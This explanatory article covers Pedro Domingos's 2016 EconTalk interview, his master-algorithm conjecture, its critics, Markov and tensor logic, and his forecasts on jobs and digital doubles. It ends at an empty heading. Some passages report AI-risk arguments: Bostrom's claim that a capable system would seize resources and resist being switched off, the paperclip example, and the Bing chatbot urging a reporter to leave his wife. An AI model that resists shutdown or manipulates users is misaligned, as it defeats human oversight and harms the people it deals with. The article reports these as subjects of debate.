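# Pedro Domingos on EconTalk (2016): the master algorithm and the case against fearing an AI takeover

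## The interview and the machine learning behind it

On 9 May 2016 EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts, released his interview with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. They discussed machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out a rule or a program from data instead of having people write it. Domingos had recently published *The Master Algorithm*, a book on the subject for general readers. In it he conjectured that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data, and he expected it to reshape society. He also held that AI would keep serving human goals however capable it became. Some prominent people at the time feared instead that very intelligent machines might take over and gain lasting control over people against their will.

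According to his CV, Domingos studied in Lisbon and received his doctorate from the University of California, Irvine, in 1997. His dissertation was titled "A Unified Approach to Concept Learning", so he was interested in unification nearly twenty years before he spoke to Roberts. He joined the University of Washington in 1999, became a full professor in 2012 and has been emeritus since 2020. His book had just come out when he appeared on Robohub's *Talking Machines* in September 2015. In 2016 he gave more than thirty invited talks, including one at a White House workshop on AI law and policy.

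Roberts came to the subject as an outsider, best known for explaining economics to the public. EconTalk's archive goes back to 2006. Fellow economist Tyler Cowen called him the godfather of economics podcasting when introducing him on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator (Ep. 68)* (2019).

The episode with Domingos lasts an hour and six minutes. In the summary of EconTalk's *Pedro Domingos on Machine Learning and the Master Algorithm* (2016), the producers described him as "fundamentally an optimist" about what machine learning could do with ever more data. Neither that summary nor the long transcript excerpt in Afflictor's blog post on the episode, *In Steps Large And Small, By Trial And Error, Great Conceptual Leaps*, mentions a takeover. Domingos gave his reasons for not fearing one in his book, and returned to the subject in Scientific American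 in September 2018, in an article with a subtitle saying that AI "will serve our species, not control it".

### How a computer learns a rule

Ordinary programming requires someone who knows the procedure. A programmer can write a payroll program by looking up the tax rules and spelling out every step in "painstaking detail", as Domingos put it to Worrall (2015) in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*. Nobody can write out such steps for identifying junk mail, because people recognise it at a glance without being able to say exactly how, and the senders keep changing their wording.

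In ordinary programming, the computer takes data and an algorithm and produces an output, whereas in machine learning it takes data and the desired output and produces the algorithm. Domingos drew this contrast as two diagrams in his lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Intelligence*. For a spam filter, the data are old messages, and the desired outputs are the labels "spam" and "not spam" that people have already given them.

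By 2012 there were thousands of learning algorithms, with hundreds more appearing every year. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, an article for practitioners published that year, Domingos described all of them as combinations of three components. The representation is the form in which a learner expresses what it learns, and it determines which rules are possible. For example, a learner that can only express rules about the words in a message will never discover that spam tends to arrive at three in the morning. The evaluation function, or objective function, scores how good a candidate rule is. Optimization is the search for the candidate with the best score. *The Master Algorithm* divides the field into five schools, and according to the Times Higher Education review of the book, each school has these three components.

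An invented example shows how the parts work together. Suppose a person collects 100 messages, 40 of them spam, and chooses a simple representation: a rule is a list of words, and a message counts as spam if it contains every word on the list. One rule lists only the word "free". It flags all 40 spam messages but also 4 genuine ones, for a total of 4 errors. A second rule lists both "free" and "winner". It flags no genuine messages but misses 9 spam messages, for a total of 9 errors. If the evaluation function counts errors, and fewer is better, the learner keeps the first rule.

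Now suppose the same person decides that losing a genuine letter is ten times as bad as having to delete an advertisement. The score to minimise becomes

10 × (genuine messages thrown out) + (spam messages let through).

| Words on the list | Genuine messages thrown out | Spam let through | Errors | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| "free", "winner" | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

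This time the learner keeps the second rule. The messages, the candidates and the search are the same. Only the score has changed, and a person chose it. Domingos's case against takeover rests on the learner having no preference of its own between the two rules and keeping whichever one the evaluation function scores better.

The optimization is trivial with two candidates but gets harder with more. A dictionary of 100,000 words yields about five billion two-word lists. A greedy search, one of the standard methods in Domingos's article, would first find the best single word and then the best word to add to it. That takes about 200,000 trials but may miss a better pair.

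The person cares about how the rule handles tomorrow's mail, not the 100 old messages, but nobody can score a rule on messages that haven't arrived. Domingos gives an example of overfitting in which a learner gets 100% of its training examples right but only 50% of new ones, when it could have produced a rule that got 75% of both. His first precaution is to hold back some labelled examples and test the finished rule on them.

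He also drew a more general lesson, that the objective function is "only a proxy for the true goal", so a search that stops short of the best possible score can end up with a better rule than one that finds it. Domingos was writing about classifiers such as spam filters, which at worst lose someone's mail, but people who worry about takeover start from much the same observation. A sufficiently powerful search can find candidates that score well but do badly on what the designer wanted.

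### Robby the Robot and the box of toys

The objective function came up in the interview too, by way of a box of stuffed animals. Roberts had read aloud a passage from the book about how much a child learns in its first three years, and he asked about Robby the Robot, an imagined machine that would learn as a child does. In the exchange that Afflictor reprinted, Domingos called this the one route to human-level AI that people know is guaranteed to work, since human beings are the proof that it can. Engineers would give a robot the capabilities of a newborn's mind and then the experiences of a newborn, and two or three years later they would have solved the problem. (The "if" in that plan is carrying most of the weight, because nobody knew how to specify the capabilities of a newborn's mind.)

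Roberts then described going through the basement with his wife and finding toys their children had once loved. The children would feel a stab of nostalgia on seeing them, he said, but he couldn't imagine that Robby ever would. He asked Domingos whether he was wrong.

Domingos said he didn't know, but he thought a robot would need something like emotions in order to learn. In his account, fear, pleasure and pain evolved to steer people towards useful behaviour and away from harmful behaviour, and engineers already know how to give a robot the functional equivalent, an objective function. He thought people would probably never know for sure whether the robot really felt anything, but he expected them to treat emotional-seeming machines as if they had emotions, and often to credit them with more emotion than they have, "because we project our humanity into them".

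Roberts wasn't satisfied ("It doesn't seem the same") and turned to consciousness, citing the philosophers David Chalmers and Thomas Nagel, who doubt that present-day science can explain it. Domingos guessed that scientists would have a satisfying model of consciousness within fifty years, probably built on concepts they don't yet have. He thought no objective test could capture the subjective core, but he expected people to stop fretting about it, as they stopped fretting about the mystery of life once they understood DNA.

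Roberts questions here whether a machine could have an inner life, which is a separate matter from whether it could be dangerous. A system that feels nothing can still search very effectively for whatever its objective function rewards, and Domingos himself says the functional part is what engineers can build.

### The fear of takeover, 2014 to 2016

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than any other book to bring AI takeover to public attention. Roberts interviewed Bostrom on EconTalk a year and a half before he interviewed Domingos. In that episode, *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence*, released on 1 December 2014, Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than humans will threaten human existence unless people act beforehand to reduce the risk.

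He argues that a very capable system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it reach the goal. The system doesn't have to hate anyone. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine that is given the job of making paperclips and ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. In terms of the spam example, the evaluation function counts paperclips, and its author forgot to include a penalty for anything else.

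Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk soon brought the worry to a much larger audience. Hawking, a physicist, told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that developing AI was "summoning the demon". The Economist quoted Musk's line at the start of a review of three new books, including Domingos's. The reviewer presented the books as replies to such warnings and to forecasts that algorithms would wipe out white-collar work. Domingos was therefore arguing against both kinds of pessimism when Roberts interviewed him.

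### How Roberts's own view moved

Bostrom had not persuaded Roberts. In EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), recorded in March and released on 3 April, Roberts called himself a sceptic and recalled that he used to say "just unplug it if it gets out of control". He congratulated Hoel, a neuroscientist, on being the first person to make him alarmed about AI.

Hoel had written a scene in which other human species, all now extinct, invite *Homo sapiens* to join them at the campfire because the newcomer has better tools. Roberts said the scene made the hair on his neck stand up and opened him to the possibility that the more analytical arguments carried some weight. He had also been affected by the transcript of a New York Times reporter's long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told the reporter it loved him and urged him to leave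 his wife. Roberts thought it read like the words of a psychotic person.

Hoel's argument bears directly on what Domingos had told Roberts seven years before. Roberts put the sceptic's case to Hoel that a chatbot completes text, isn't sentient, and isn't going to have desires. Hoel answered with an analogy for how engineers train such a system. Alien neuroscientists want a child to do better at mathematics. Without explaining anything, they scan the child's brain during a test on which the child gets half the answers right, then rewire the brain so that more of the answers would have been right. On a fresh test the child gets 80%. The aliens picked the test, but they still don't know how the child is solving the problems or what else the rewiring has done.

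Hoel then said that natural selection optimized humans for spreading their genes, yet people also do many other things, and these are what make a highly intelligent creature dangerous. In 2016 Domingos had used the same comparison to reassure listeners, saying that evolution gave people drives that steer them right and that engineers can do the same for robots. But evolution "scored" our ancestors on offspring, and humans still invented contraception. Domingos's argument depends on the idea that choosing a machine's score also means choosing what it will pursue, which is wrong if Hoel's reading of the comparison is the better one.

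Roberts continued to host both camps. On 8 May 2023 he released EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), in which Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, insisted that everyone on earth will die once AI becomes smarter than people. He also interviewed Cowen that month. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen tells the worriers to make a more convincing case and objects that they are too ready to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Roberts shared some of Cowen's unease about empowering the state. When Hoel proposed treating AI as a public problem on the model of climate change, Roberts replied that some people just want to be in control.

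## A single learning algorithm for all knowledge

Domingos's central conjecture in *The Master Algorithm* is that "all knowledge—past, present, and future—can be derived from data by a single ..." Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, singled out this sentence in his SIAM News review, *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015). He praised the book's explanations but attacked its thesis.

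The conjecture is that one algorithm would be enough to learn all knowledge in every field. It is easy to confuse with two much weaker claims that hardly anyone disputes. The first is that one algorithm can be useful in many fields. In a passage of the book that the readers' site Babelio reproduces, Domingos gives the example of Naïve Bayes, a learner that fits in a single short equation and can both diagnose patients and filter spam. The second is that people can combine several algorithms in one system, as Domingos did for symbolic and analogical learning in his dissertation.

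How much further depends on what "universal" means. In a 2015 talk at Google, Domingos said that each of the five schools already has a general-purpose learner, with a mathematical proof that it can learn anything if it gets enough data. By that standard, researchers already have five master algorithms. But a learner that memorises cases can also learn anything once it has been given every case, and a hundred yes-or-no features give about 10³⁰ cases. So the conjecture is only interesting if the learner needs a reasonable amount of data and computing time. Domingos thought the results of "perhaps a few hundred key experiments" might be enough for physics, which Davis called too low by at least a factor of one hundred.

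Domingos's favourite comparison for the master algorithm was the universal Turing machine, the theoretical model of a general-purpose computer. In Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015), he said that before computers existed, nobody imagined that one machine could do two totally different things. He called the computer a universal deductive machine, and the master algorithm would be its inductive counterpart, working from particular facts to general rules.

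### The five schools

Symbolists run deduction backwards. If Socrates is human and humans are mortal, you can deduce that Socrates is mortal. A symbolist learner starts with the facts that Socrates is human and mortal, looks for the missing rule that connects them, and checks the rule against other humans in the data. A robot biologist called Eve used this method to find a potential malaria drug, designing and running its own experiments.

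Connectionists build networks of simplified neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on a signal. Suppose a network outputs 0.2 for a picture of a cat when the right answer is 1. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in the last layer contributed to the error, then does the same for each earlier layer, back to the input. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

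Evolutionaries keep a population of candidate programs, score them, and breed the best ones with some random mutation. Collins (2017) points out in *Pedro Domingos’s The Master Algorithm* that a neural network starts with a predetermined structure, while a genetic algorithm can learn the structure as well.

Bayesians begin with many hypotheses, give each a probability, and raise the probability of those that fit the data. They then combine the predictions of all the hypotheses, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Analogizers look for stored cases that resemble the new one and reuse the answer, but they have difficulty deciding what counts as resemblance. In an example from Domingos's 2012 article, only two of 100 features affect the answer. Noise from the other 98 drowns out those two, and the learner does no better than guessing.

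The strengths and weaknesses here are mostly Domingos's judgements, as he summed them up in the 2018 Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*.

| School | Central method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Inverse deduction | Reasoning and common-sense knowledge; rules combine freely | Vision, speech and other perception |
| Connectionists | Backpropagation | Vision and speech | Reasoning and common-sense knowledge |
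| Evolutionaries | Genetic programming | Harder problems than neural networks can solve | Can take a very long time |
| Bayesians | Bayesian inference | Small amounts of data; handles uncertainty | Can cost too much with big data |
| Analogizers | Similarity-based learning, such as kernel machines | Learns from a few examples | Confused by too much information about each example |

The five schools of machine learning rarely share the same weaknesses, so Domingos wanted one algorithm with the key features of all five. He was less sure that anyone could create it by combining existing methods. He told Fast Forward Labs in an interview that he expected the unifying theory to come from "ideas people haven't had yet".

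### Domingos's candidate

Domingos did offer a candidate for the master algorithm, with Markov logic networks as the representation, posterior probability as the evaluation function, and genetic search with gradient ascent as the optimization. The Daily Beast's *The Search for the God Algorithm* quotes his book's summary of this candidate as an example of the book's harder prose.

A Markov logic network, which Domingos and Matthew Richardson introduced in 2006, is a set of logical rules with a weight on each. In ordinary logic, a single healthy smoker refutes the rule "smoking implies cancer". In Markov logic the healthy smoker is merely improbable, and the weight determines how improbable. The formula is

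P(x) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x)) / Z

Here x is one complete state of the world, a list of whether each basic statement is true or false. The weight of rule i is wᵢ, and nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which that rule holds in state x, such as the number of people for whom a rule about people holds. The sum Σᵢ runs over all the rules, and exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that sum. Z is the sum of these exponentials over every possible state, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

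In *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, Domingos and Lowd (2019) give "smoking causes cancer" a weight of 1.5 in an illustrative list of rules. In *How to Compute Probability in MLN*, Cheng (2012) works through the smallest version of the example, with one rule and one person, and keeps the weight as a variable. Setting the weight to 1.5 gives the following results for the four possible states.

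| Smokes | Has cancer | Rule holds | exp(1.5 × n) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0.07 |

A non-smoker satisfies the rule with or without cancer, because the rule applies only to smokers. Z is the sum of the fourth column, about 14.4. If the person is known to smoke, only the last two rows remain, and the probability of cancer is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1), or 0.82. For a non-smoker it is 0.5, since the network contains no information either way. The 0.82 follows from the chosen weight and isn't a medical estimate. Raising the weight to 5 would raise the probability for a smoker above 0.99, and with an infinite weight the rule would hold without exception, as in ordinary logic.

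The two smoking rows add up to 0.38, so the rule also makes smoking less likely than not, before anyone has looked at data on smokers. A rule in such a network affects the probability of everything it mentions, so a person can't read its weight as the probability of one statement.

In practice a learner has to find both the weights and the rules. It finds the weights by gradient ascent. With a weight of 1.5, the network predicts that the rule holds for 93% of people. If the rule holds for 97% of the people in the data, a higher weight makes the data more probable, so the learner raises the weight in small steps until the prediction matches the data. It finds new rules by genetic search, which mutates and recombines old ones. It scores each network by its posterior probability, calculated by multiplying how probable the network makes the data by how plausible the network was beforehand.

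The recipe takes its rules from the symbolists, its score from the Bayesians, its search for rules from the evolutionaries and its step-by-step adjustment of weights from the connectionists. It doesn't mention similarity, the analogizers' central idea, by name.

Domingos's group built software along these lines and named it Alchemy, as a reminder that machine learning was still closer to alchemy than to chemistry. According to The Daily Beast, it had learned more than a million patterns from the web, including the concept of a planet and the fact that planets orbit stars. Daniel Seita, reviewing the book on his blog in 2016, objected that its account of the master algorithm relied almost entirely on Domingos's own decade-old research, and he was still confused at the end about how anyone would build on it.

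The main technical obstacle is computing Z. If the example also includes friendship, so that smoking can spread among friends, two people already need eight basic statements and 256 states. Ten people need 120 statements, which gives more than 10³⁶ states. Domingos and Lowd acknowledge that exact calculation is usually intractable in networks with many variables and loops, so the software has to approximate. According to *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025), no known algorithm can compute these probabilities for every network, or estimate them to any desired accuracy, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of objects and the length of the rules and the question.

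### Arguments from five sciences

Even if this candidate fails, a better one might exist, and in the book's second chapter Domingos draws on five sciences to argue that one does. From neuroscience, he cites the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has much the same structure throughout. This suggests the brain uses one learning procedure for sight, hearing and everything else. His other example of a working learning algorithm is evolution. He told his audience at Google that by some standards it is an even greater one than the brain, because it made the brain, the body and every other form of life.

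Domingos takes from physics the idea that a few simple laws underlie an enormous variety of phenomena, so a learner suited to such regularities could learn a great deal. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, similarly argues that the brain's apparent complexity is a poor reason to rule out a simple explanation of intelligence, since the diversity of life also looked hopelessly complicated until natural selection explained it. Domingos also draws on statistics, where Bayes' theorem gives a single formula for revising any belief given any evidence.

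The argument from computer science concerns NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A programmer can translate any NP-complete problem into any other, so a fast method for one would be a fast method for all of them. Domingos took this as a sign that a single learner might be enough for all of learning.

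Davis called this collection of arguments incoherent. In his view, Domingos uses "data", "single", "universal", "learning" and "algorithm" in different senses from one argument to the next, so they support different conclusions. For example, the data for evolution are births and deaths over billions of years, whereas a statistician's data may be a table of measurements. Davis's own example is the cortex. Domingos appeals to its uniformity, but in chapter 9 he considers a master algorithm that collects votes from several very different algorithms. A uniform cortex would be evidence against a master algorithm of this kind.

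Whether the brain uses a single learning algorithm is disputed. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* favours the idea, but describes a rival view in which the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and any general learning happens only in particular modules.

Davis thought NP-complete problems supported the opposite of Domingos's conclusion. All of them reduce to satisfiability, yet there are probably tens of thousands of algorithms for solving particular ones, depending on the details of the problem and what the user wants from the solution. Because these problems can be translated into one another, a fast solver for one would be enough for all of them. Nobody has such a solver, so specialised methods are useful.

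The blog *Computational Complexity* (2016) took the same criticism further. It argued that circuits of logic gates can express everything the five schools' models can, so a true master algorithm would find the smallest circuit that fits the data. Such an algorithm would also break cryptography and factor large numbers. Domingos had written that an algorithm able to learn to solve satisfiability would have a good claim to being the master algorithm, and the post's response was "Good luck with that". One reader commented that a learner only has to work on real-world data, not on the worst cases a theorist can construct.

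That seems right, and it leaves a claim that is still worthwhile, though weaker than the original sentence. The brain and evolution show that very general learners exist, but people can't learn everything from the data they receive, and evolution took billions of years. Davis's objections leave the conjecture open, but they remove most of the support that the five arguments were supposed to give one another.

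### No free lunch

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems seem at first to refute Domingos. Wolpert proved that no learner can beat random guessing on average across all the possible functions it might have to learn. The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor, traces the idea to David Hume's observation that inference from past to future can never be fully reliable.

A spam filter illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose it has learned from a thousand messages and labels two new ones as spam. Either both are spam, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Across these four cases, the filter gets two, one, one and zero labels right, an average of one out of two. Any other pair of labels has the same average. In the book, Domingos presents this as a contest with a devil's advocate, who takes any world in which a learner does well and builds an "antiworld" by flipping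 the label of every case not in the learner's data. The data so far are the same in both worlds, so the learner can't distinguish them.

Domingos had replied in 2012 that the functions people want to learn aren't drawn evenly from all those that are mathematically possible. Similar cases tend to have similar answers, most things depend on only a few others, and complexity is usually limited. These general assumptions are often enough to do very well. He compared induction to a lever because it turns a little knowledge into a lot, though it needs some knowledge to start with.

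*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes one version of this reply precise. It replaces the even average with one that favours simple functions and shows that a free lunch then exists. However, the algorithms with the best properties are computable only in the limit: a computer can approach their answers but cannot determine when it has reached them. Domingos might not have wanted to rely on simplicity anyway. In another passage that Babelio reproduces, he writes that simple theories are preferable because they take less effort to think with and less computation, "not because we necessarily expect them to be more accurate".

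The reply works as a defence of machine learning, but it weakens the conjecture, because knowledge now comes from data plus assumptions rather than from data alone. Domingos accepted this when he told Fast Forward Labs that a master algorithm should have two inputs, "data and knowledge". It is still an open question, which no theorem decides, whether one modest set of assumptions can serve physics, medicine and spam equally well, or whether each field needs so many of its own that "single" stops meaning much.

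### What neural networks did next

In 2015 Domingos described, with evident doubt, the view that backpropagation was all anyone needed. On this view, it had solved vision and speech, and the job would be done once it solved language. In 2018 he still thought deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, was not good for "acquiring commonsense knowledge and reasoning".

That judgement is out of date, at least on reasoning. Large language models are neural networks that learn by backpropagation, and in 2026 they settled research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in May in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In July the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, examined a counterexample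 that the AI model Fable had helped to find, and noted that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. By November OpenAI had an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, and Andreas Maier described the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

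Most of the credit for this progress goes to one school. Its learning algorithm got this far without inverse deduction or genetic programming. Symbolic methods play a part, because proof checkers such as Lean, which OpenAI's matrix work used, come from the logical tradition. But Lean checks proofs by rules that people wrote and doesn't learn, whereas Domingos wanted a learner that acquires the logical rules.

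Attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, compares each word in a text with the others and gives more influence to the ones that match best. This looks a good deal like the analogizers' method, so a supporter of the combination could cite it, but connectionists introduced it in 2014. In 2017 researchers built the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, around attention. Domingos had said in 2015 that the answer would come from ideas people hadn't had yet. The transformer may count as one, but it came from a single school.

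None of this proves the conjecture. The evidence best supports the modest claim that one algorithm can be useful in many fields, though in a much stronger form than most people would have accepted in 2015. The models also learned from an enormous body of human writing, including mathematics that people had already worked out, which is closer to Domingos's "data and knowledge" than to deriving everything from raw observation. Proofs are a poor test of common sense, the other half of his 2018 complaint.

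### From Markov logic to tensor logic

Domingos kept working on unification after the book. Several titles in his list of publications concern how much computation it takes to calculate probabilities. "The Sum-Product Theorem" (2016), with Abram Friesen, is about models that stay tractable. Others combine ideas from two schools. He and Robert Gens published "Compositional Kernel Machines" in 2017, and in 2024 he gave a talk in Lisbon called "Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines", which would make the connectionists' networks an example of the analogizers' method.

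His most ambitious attempt since the book is a programming language. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, now lists Markov logic among the formalisms held back by the cost of inference and proposes a different common ground for logic and neural networks. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a table with rows and columns. Let S[x,y] be 1 if x is the sister of y and 0 otherwise, and let P[y,z] be 1 if y is a parent of z. The rule "x is the aunt of z if x is the sister of a parent of z" then becomes

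A[x,z] = H(Σ_y S[x,y] P[y,z])

where H turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 alone. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Dan's father, the term for Bob is 1 × 1, the sum is positive, and Ann is Dan's aunt. A simple artificial neuron also multiplies pairs of numbers, adds up the products and applies H, except that its weights can be any numbers instead of just 0 and 1. So a logical rule and a neuron are the same operation on different types of number. Domingos writes out a whole transformer in about a dozen such equations.

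He then lets similar objects "borrow" conclusions from each other, and a setting called temperature controls how freely they do so. At zero the program only deduces, and as the temperature rises it reasons more by analogy. Domingos argues that at a low enough temperature such a system would be immune to hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce. The paper supports this with derivations but has no experiments.

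Tensor logic covers the symbolists, connectionists, Bayesians and analogizers, but has no separate section for the evolutionaries, who supplied the search for rules in 2015. In tensor logic, learning mostly means adjusting numbers in equations whose form is already given, which is roughly the evolutionaries' complaint about neural networks.

*Implementing Tensor Logic* (January 2026) reported an early test. It first confirmed that logical rules and tensor operations gave identical answers when tracing chains of relationships. A program then filled in missing links in FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about people, places and things. The program's mean reciprocal rank was 0.307. This measure averages the scores for each question, which are 1 if the right answer is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. On questions that required chaining several facts, with the direct links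 removed from the training data, the program scored 0.335. The tests weren't meant to achieve the best available performance, and the paper left open whether extensions could close the gap with the leading methods while keeping the reasoning easy to inspect.

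## What Domingos expected learning machines to do to society

The most ambitious use Domingos proposed for a master algorithm was curing cancer. In the *Prologue to The Master Algorithm* (2015), he explained that cancer is many diseases and that tumours mutate as they spread, so doctors can't expect one drug to cure them all. He thought the surest way to kill a tumour would be to sequence its genome, work out which drugs would destroy it without harming the patient, and perhaps design a new drug for that case. He compared this to Amazon picking a book for a customer, but he warned an audience at Google that recommending a drug is orders of magnitude harder, because the learner needs a model of how a cell works, including how genes make proteins that in turn regulate the genes.

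In October 2015, he told Worrall that smartphones would fairly soon detect an approaching heart attack and call an ambulance. In the longer term, he expected people's immune systems to download instructions from the internet for fighting a new virus.

The cancer forecast is hard to judge. Domingos said a cure was well beyond the learners of 2015 and would depend on the master algorithm, which he thought might arrive tomorrow or take hundreds of years. A more modest forecast doesn't depend on the master algorithm. Drug development is expensive largely because some drugs fail late, in full human trials. Domingos told the podcaster Christopher Kelly in December 2016 that using a learner to predict even a few of those failures saves the cost of the trials (*Pedro Domingos transcript*, 2016).

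Domingos expected all of science to speed up, mainly because software is cheap to copy. Once there is one robot scientist like Eve, he said at Google, nothing stops anyone from making a million. Each copy would also need its own laboratory equipment, however. Programs can make discoveries more cheaply by reading papers. One paper may report that B causes disease A, and another that C blocks B, without anyone having noticed that C might treat A. Domingos told Kelly that programs able to read the whole biomedical literature had already found a few such connections.

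In the book Domingos went further and promised a unified view of all science. Davis called this fantasy in his SIAM News review, arguing that even if one algorithm derived every theory from data, the result could still be a collection of separate theories. Davis's objection doesn't apply to the claim about speed, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 support, at least in a field where computers can check the answers without a laboratory.

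### Cheaper intelligence and jobs

In his 2018 Scientific American article, Domingos wrote that the main effect of machine learning would be to make intelligence much cheaper. People would then use it for things that hadn't been worth the money, which would create new jobs and transform old ones. If a lawyer charges $300 to read a contract, for example, nobody will pay that to check a $200 gym membership. But if software does it for $2, millions of people may have their small contracts checked, and some of the checks will uncover disputes that need a lawyer. Whether this work makes up for the routine reading lawyers lose depends on how much of it still needs a person.

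Domingos thought the professions were more exposed to automation than most people assumed. He told Worrall that doctors and lawyers are much easier to automate than street sweepers, because routine mental work is easy for a computer, while moving around in the physical world and using common sense are hard.

His statements about work as a whole are hard to reconcile unless they apply to different times. According to the review in The Daily Beast, he predicted that the master algorithm would eliminate all jobs and free everyone for a life of leisure. But in a passage of *The Master Algorithm* addressed to workers, he calls the computer "your tool, not your adversary" and promises that machine learning will turn an engineer into a "superengineer". According to Collins, the book also forecasts that every job will be better than it is today.

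Domingos told the Seattle Times that some occupations would disappear and many others would appear over the next five to twenty years. In the long run, but still "in our lifetime", he expected computers and robots to do everything better than people. Perhaps only 25 percent of people would then work, which he thought could be great if everyone had a guaranteed income. The University of Washington's computer science department reprinted his remarks in January 2016 (UW CSE, 2016).

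Roberts interviewed Domingos in May. The EconTalk producers list the workplace among the episode's subjects but don't record a forecast about jobs. In December Domingos told Kelly that some jobs would disappear and many new ones would be created, but that most would change, with people working alongside machines. "If you have a horse, you don't try to outrun it," he said. "You ride it." He had made much the same near-term forecast in January, so he is unlikely to have told Roberts anything very different.

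Domingos's long-term forecast did change. In January 2016 he expected that within a lifetime there would be no work left that people do better than machines. By 2018 he expected effects similar to those of earlier automation, and thought the day when AI could do every human task was "still very distant, if it ever comes". He pointed out that most Americans were farmers two hundred years ago and that machines replaced almost all of them without causing mass unemployment. But farm workers could move to factories and offices because a tractor can't do factory or office work. The comparison is reassuring only as long as people can move to work that they do better than machines.

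Results from the Remote Labor Index make the earlier date look more plausible, at least for work done on a computer. The benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. The best agent still falls short on most projects, and a job involves more than a series of well-defined projects, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year makes "very distant" hard to defend.

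Employment has changed far less. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number of call centre jobs worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove the chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In 2018, Domingos expected roughly this kind of gradual decline, with many workers moving to related jobs, but the lower pay doesn't fit the book's promise that every job will be better.

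### The digital double

Domingos's most distinctive forecast was the digital double, a learned model of a person that acts on that person's behalf. He called it a "personal model" in a November 2015 Wall Street Journal column. In the extract that UW CSE (2015) published, he predicted that it would be more indispensable than a smartphone within a decade, and that the company providing it might become the world's first trillion-dollar business.

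Amazon has records of what a person buys and Google has records of what she searches for, but each has only "a little sliver" of her, as Domingos said in Marketplace's *Is this the rise of the robots?*. The double would learn from all such data together, along with data from wearable devices, smart speakers, thermostats, phone masts and cameras. Later, an augmented-reality headset might add a continuous record of what she sees and does. A learning algorithm would use these data to build a model of her tastes, beliefs and habits that predicts how she would respond in any given situation.

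The double then uses the model to try out options for its owner. It reads every book on Amazon and recommends the few she is most likely to enjoy. It researches cars and haggles with the dealer's software. It interviews for every suitable job and arranges real interviews for the most promising ones. It goes on simulated dates with other people's doubles, perhaps a thousand times, and ranks the candidates by how well the dates went on average. The owner goes on the real date and tells the double whether she liked it, and the model learns from her answer.

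Simulating a thousand dates averages out the luck of any one conversation, but it doesn't correct errors in the model of its owner's taste, because those errors affect every date. Even a small error rate produces many bad matches when the search is wide. Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 would suit her, and the double correctly picks 9 of them but also picks 5% of the other 990. About 50 of the roughly 59 people on the shortlist would then be wrong for her.

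Someone in the Google audience asked Domingos what would stop such a recommender from steering a person down a particular path and so making its own predictions come true. He answered that it would detect when the person was unhappy and try something else. Such feedback works for a bad date, but a person can't give feedback on a job the recommender never showed them.

He thought people would gain control over their lives because they could make choices they now lack the time or knowledge to make. The decade in his 2015 forecast ended in November 2025, and by 2018 he was predicting the double "within a decade or so" of that year. In a June 2023 article for the Portuguese newspaper Expresso, quoted in *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence* (2023), he foresaw "an infinity of personal assistants" for everyone. The agents in the Remote Labor Index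 are assistants of a sort, but they carry out a client's brief rather than predict what the client would choose.

### The data bank

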